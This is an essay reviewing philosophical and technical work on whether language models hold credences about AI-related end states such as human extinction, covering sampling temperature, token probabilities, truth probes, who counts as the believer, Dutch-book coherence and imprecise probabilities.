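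They don't require accuracy on every subject. Someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language starts with whether it is raining, not with monetary policy. They exclude claims such as "artificial intelligence will surpass human intelligence within the next decade" from an accuracy test because nobody knows whether they are true.

Herrmann and Levinstein also answer the common argument that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. Training rewards the model for predicting words, but that doesn't tell us how it does so, and keeping track of what is true could help. Evolution similarly favoured people who left many descendants, and people still ended up with many true beliefs.

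They recommend looking inside models partly because behaviour offered little evidence in 2024, when models mostly wrote text and had no use for money. That reason has weakened now that AI agents carry out long tasks. Their other reason still holds. Anyone with access to a model's internals can read and change all of its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), which nobody can do with a brain.

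### Doubts about credences

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They use "credence" to mean a real mental state, of the same kind people have, that helps cause behaviour. They also argue that the usual methods may not reveal such states even if models have them.

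One method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The result depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model answers "yes" to "Will humans be extinct by 2100?" in 10 percent of runs and "no" in the rest, so the odds of "yes" are 1 to 9. At temperature $T$ the odds become

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^{1/T}$$

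At a temperature of 0.5 the model says "yes" in 1.2 percent of runs, and at 2 it says "yes" in 25 percent. A credence stored in the network can't depend on a setting the user chooses. Keeling and Street accept that a temperature of 1 is a defensible choice, because training typically uses it, but even then they see no clear reason why the frequency of an answer should match a credence. There is reason to expect a mismatch for forecasts, because someone who puts extinction at 10 percent and has to answer yes or no should say "no" every time.

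Token probabilities have a related problem, because they measure how likely a model is to write a word, and a credence is a degree of confidence in a claim. A researcher can add up the probabilities of "yes", "sure" and "absolutely", but Keeling and Street ask what to do with a model that gives "yes" 70 percent and "probably" 12 percent. It is unclear how to combine the chance of writing "probably" with the confidence that the word expresses. This is harder for forecasts, since "unlikely" is often a more natural answer than "yes" or "no".

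Keeling and Street argue that a stated probability can't directly show a credence because the model draws the number partly at random. This is right about any single answer, but a noisy measurement can still be informative. In Smolin and Wilder's later study, one stated probability predicted the best models' choices nearly as well as all their other answers combined. That doesn't fully answer Keeling and Street, who are looking for a state that causes the choices. The Gemma experiment comes closer, because changing the model's internal confidence also changed its willingness to answer, but it used factual questions.

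Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with the right kind of intention, and that models can't plausibly have such intentions. If so, a model that writes "10 percent" hasn't given an estimate of anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how even new text from a model might inherit its meaning from the human writing behind it. That would make "10 percent" meaningful without making it the model's belief, just as the numbers in a printed mortality table are meaningful without being the table's beliefs.

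### What a probe could add

A probe is a small, separate program that tries to read something from a model's activations. In the simplest kind, the activations form a list of numbers $h$, and the probe calculates

$$\text{output} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Researchers train the probe on many sentences that they know to be true or false, adjusting the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the output is near 1 for the true ones and near 0 for the false ones. They can then try the probe on other sentences.

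Suppose the probe gives 0.1 for "humans will be extinct by 2100". The model may consider extinction 10 percent likely. Or it may be certain that extinction won't happen, and 0.1 is the chance that the probe has misread it. Training the probe only on settled facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France", can't separate these cases, because a capable model is nearly certain of such facts and the probe gets no examples of a 10 percent credence.

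The probe may also have learned to detect something other than truth. True statements about settled facts are usually also widely believed and easy to find online. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that seemed to identify true statements but had not been trained on negated ones. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even after some retraining.

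Kauk suspects that the models' 10 percent for end states is an average of what people have written. If so, a probe that detects common opinion would be especially misleading, because it would seem to confirm the stated figure when both only reflected published opinion. Keeling and Street point out that a probe could even succeed by detecting the model's desires, if those happened to correlate with the truth. For extinction, such a probe might respond to how terrible the event is.

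Some researchers train the probe without known answers by requiring coherence, meaning that its outputs for a sentence and its negation must add up to 1. This works even for questions nobody can answer, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd. But a coherent probe could be tracking what most people in the West believe instead of what is true, since both follow much the same rules. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore found coherence alone too weak a guide. Yamin and colleagues mention another drawback of training on known answers, which is that the labels add outside information, so the probe's output may not be purely the model's own belief.

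Researchers could build a better probe for forecasts by training it on questions with known odds, such as dice, card draws and medical cases, so that an output of 0.1 corresponds to a 10 percent chance. The prompts shouldn't state those odds, or the probe may only learn to detect the stated number. Researchers would then apply the probe to end states without retraining it, check whether its readings are coherent, and change the model's activations to see whether its forecasts and advice change too.

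Even finding a single internal state that marks truth may be difficult. Herrmann and Levinstein cite experiments from 2023 in which the pattern that marked truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. They call this weak evidence that models do not represent truth uniformly, and they expect better methods to change the findings.

### The network, the conversation or the character

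A belief needs a holder. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" to set aside the dispute over whether models really have beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as expressing that belief. He argues that the holders are virtual entities tied to a thread, meaning one conversation and its memory, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds these distinctions useful but thinks they focus on the mechanics and neglect what the interaction is like.

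Goldstein holds a similar view in a comment on a post by the blogger pauldfr. He worries that people talk of personas because they are mistakenly looking for one set of beliefs that belongs to the whole model. He would instead assign beliefs to separate agents, roughly one per conversation. Dung and Thormann (2026) describe a third family of views, on which the model plays a character. On these views, we can usefully say that the character believes things, but the model itself has no genuine mental states.

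The choice of holder decides which answers contradict each other:

| Answers | If the network believes | If each conversation believes | If the character believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and then 10% for extinction, in two fresh conversations | Contradiction | Two believers disagree | Contradiction if both have the same character |
| 10% for extinction and 95% for survival, in one conversation | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |
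| 2% as a hopeful futurist and 20% as a worried analyst, in two conversations | Contradiction, unless it is only acting | Two believers disagree | Two characters disagree |
| 10% for disempowerment, then 25% after news of an accident | No change: it gives 25% on condition that the accident happened | A belief changes | A belief changes |

The last row looks odd in the first column because a network normally doesn't change while people use it. It can't learn about an accident from a conversation, so any belief of its own must already cover what would follow if one happened.

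Most of the tests in the earlier sections use a fresh conversation for each question. If each conversation is a separate believer, Kauk's 3,220 answers are more like a poll of 3,220 short-lived individuals than of 241 models, and a Dutch book across conversations exploits a disagreement between believers. But asking every question in one conversation makes the test too easy.

Smolin and Wilder avoided both problems by branching the conversation into copies. The copies share one history, and none contains another's answers, so a contradiction between them is evidence against the model having held a belief in that conversation at the moment of the split.

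People who ask what "the model" thinks about extinction usually mean the network, or at least its default assistant character. Each user starts a new conversation, so if answers differ between conversations, one user's answer is poor evidence of what the next user will get. The right way to test what the model thinks in this sense is to compare answers across new conversations, regardless of what counts as an individual agent philosophically.

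Ordinary training can produce disagreements of this sort. Dragonevskiy (2026) proves this in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* using two writers who contribute equally to the training text. One always asserts a claim, and the other always denies it. Suppose the claim is that humans will be disempowered. The first writer uses an informal style 80 percent of the time, and the second only 20 percent. A network that has learned to predict this text perfectly will affirm the claim with a probability of 80 percent after an informal question and 20 percent after a formal one. A bettor could buy a ticket on the claim for 20 cents by asking formally and sell it for 80 cents by asking informally, for a certain profit of 60 cents.

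More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because both answers are already perfect predictions of the text. If characters hold the beliefs, the two writers disagree and nothing needs fixing. Dragonevskiy replies that a user's style is no evidence about what will happen to humanity, so an assistant shouldn't let it change the answer. That seems right for an assistant, though the proof covers only text prediction, and later training might remove the difference.

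### Understanding as protection from Dutch books

Dragonevskiy then defines a model as understanding a set of words to degree $(k, \varepsilon)$ if no bettor who combines at most $k$ linked claims can guarantee a profit above $\varepsilon$. With $k = 2$, the bettor can compare a claim with its negation or a paraphrase. With $k = 3$, the bettor can also combine claims such as "A is higher than B", "B is higher than C" and "A is higher than C". The definition is based on the idea that a word's meaning lies in the inferences it allows.

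The definition limits $k$ because complete coherence, which by de Finetti's theorem is equivalent to the absence of any Dutch book, is too hard to check in general. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no claims have over a billion combinations of answers. People can't check all of those either, so by this definition everyone's understanding is a matter of degree.

In Dragonevskiy's experiments, four small models were nearly coherent within a single question format, by a measure chosen in advance. Across two formats, one in Russian and one in English, a bettor could guarantee an average profit of 0.15 per unit staked against the version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.064 against the one with 7 billion. For the larger version, the typical profit was zero on questions about capitals, 0.43 on which of two mountains is higher, and 0.48 on which of two rivers is longer. Dragonevskiy concludes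 that this model understands "capital of" but not "higher than".

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can understand a word without knowing the facts. Someone who doesn't know which of two mountains is higher still knows what "higher" means. Dragonevskiy notes that the instability occurs on the relations the model is unsure about, which ignorance explains at least as well as misunderstanding does. Nobody knows how the century will end, so a model that understood "extinct" perfectly could easily fail the same test.

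A model can also pass a coherence test too easily. Dragonevskiy trained the smallest Qwen model to avoid Dutch books, and two of the first four runs became coherent but less accurate, in one case by answering 50 percent to everything. Adding a reward for accuracy on known facts largely solved the problem. The typical profit from betting on a statement and its negation then fell to 0.0015, compared with 0.28 for models trained only on the task, and accuracy on new facts was about the same. There are no known facts about end states to use in this way. At 7 billion parameters, profits were near zero, but most answers were close to 0 or 100 percent, which also makes coherence easy.

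The work hasn't been peer reviewed. The definition is best read as a graded version of the coherence requirement, and it would help identify the words, perhaps "disempowered" or "permanent", that cause the most contradictions.

### Does anyone have a precise probability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that a reliable probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, and that we have neither for human extinction caused by AI. That leaves personal judgment, and nobody can check how good anyone's judgment is about such an event. If they are right, a model with no meaningful probability to report is in the same position as everyone else.

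A Bayesian would reply that a probability describes a person's uncertainty, which exists even without a record or a theory. That uncertainty also shows up in choices. A government that turns down a safeguard worth buying at any risk above 5 percent is acting as if the risk is no higher than that, even if it refuses to name a number.

This is a good reason to use numbers in decisions, but it doesn't establish that anyone has a precise probability. A single choice only shows which side of a threshold someone is on. An official might buy the safeguard if the threshold were 1 percent and refuse it at 20 percent, while at thresholds in between the decision might depend on how an adviser described it. Those choices fit a range of probabilities much better than a single value such as 7 percent.

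The objection is stronger as advice about how much to trust the numbers than as an argument that nobody has beliefs. A person can sincerely hold a 10 percent credence for bad reasons, and perhaps a model can too, but governments would still have no good reason to base a policy on that credence.

Ranges have coherence rules of their own. Dragonevskiy restates a result from Peter Walley's work on imprecise probabilities: a set of ranges avoids a certain loss if at least one probability distribution lies within all of them. For the five end states, with lower ends $l_i$ and upper ends $u_i$, this means

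$$\sum_i l_i \le 1 \le \sum_i u_i$$

The invented model's answers, from the single list and from the separate questions, suggest ranges of 5 to 10 percent for extinction, 10 to 15 for disempowerment, 5 to 10 for collapse, exactly 45 for "anything else" and 35 to 40 for flourishing. The lower ends add up to 100, so the only probabilities within these ranges that total 100 are those in the original list. If the range for "anything else" is widened to 40 to 50 percent, many distributions fit. The three catastrophes can then total 20 to 25 percent, because the other two outcomes take up at least 75. An answer of 30 to 40 percent for "a lasting catastrophe" in a separate session would contradict these ranges.

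Giving ranges lets a model admit ignorance and still be coherent. As Dragonevskiy puts it, a wide range can be honest, but a set of ranges is incoherent if no probability distribution fits all of them, however wide they are. A model could avoid every contradiction by answering "0 to 100 percent" to every question, so a study would also have to report how wide the ranges are. The experiments did not train models to give ranges.

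### What a 90 percent interval means

Kauk asks for a 90 percent interval around the probability. That request would be clear for drawing a red ball from an urn, where the probability is the share of red balls and the interval either contains that share or doesn't. Humanity has only one future, so there is no such share for the interval to contain.

A model could understand the request in several ways. It might believe that the world is either fairly safe, with a 2 percent risk, or dangerous, with an 18 percent risk, and answer 2 to 18. It might forecast what its own estimate would be after learning more, or describe the spread of published estimates. It might also give a range because it can't choose between the values in it, but then "90 percent confident" has no clear meaning. Kauk's results on reasoning could have a different explanation under each reading. If more reasoning raises the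 upper end, the model may have thought of more ways its estimate could be wrong, or it may have recalled more experts with alarming estimates.

The prompt could specify which reading is intended. In the accident example, the model gives a 24 percent chance that its estimate at the end of 2032 will be 25 percent, and a 76 percent chance that it will be 5.3 percent. If a researcher asks for a 90 percent interval for that future estimate, assuming that nothing else relevant happens, the interval has to include both 5.3 and 25 percent, because leaving out either would exclude more than 10 percent of the probability. An answer of 8 to 12 percent would contradict the model's other answers, and the researcher could detect the contradiction without waiting until 2032.

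### Requirements and tests

An interpretationist can do without the two rows on internal states in the table below, while for a representationalist they are essential.

| Requirement | Test | Possible without outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| The wording doesn't change the probability | Describe the same end state in several ways and compare the gaps with the noise | Yes |
| The probability fits the model's others | Calculate the arbitrage profit over many linked questions | Yes |
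| It follows from wider assumptions | Use a few assumptions to predict answers held out of the fitting | Yes |
| It responds properly to evidence | Compare its changes with the model's own likelihoods | Yes |
| It guides choices | Vary thresholds, prices and news, and see whether the advice follows | Yes |
| It includes everything the choices reveal about the outcome | See whether adding the choices improves the forecast | No |
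| It is accurate | Score the model's forecasts | No, only nearer questions can stand in |
| One internal state encodes it | Train a probe on questions with known odds and apply it to end states | Partly: training needs known answers, but checking coherence doesn't |
| The model uses that state | Change the state and watch the forecasts and advice | Yes, once a probe has found it |
| It belongs to an identifiable believer | Compare branches of one conversation, fresh conversations and different characters | Yes |
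| A range around it has a clear meaning | Look for a distribution that fits all the ranges, and compare intervals with expected updates | Yes |
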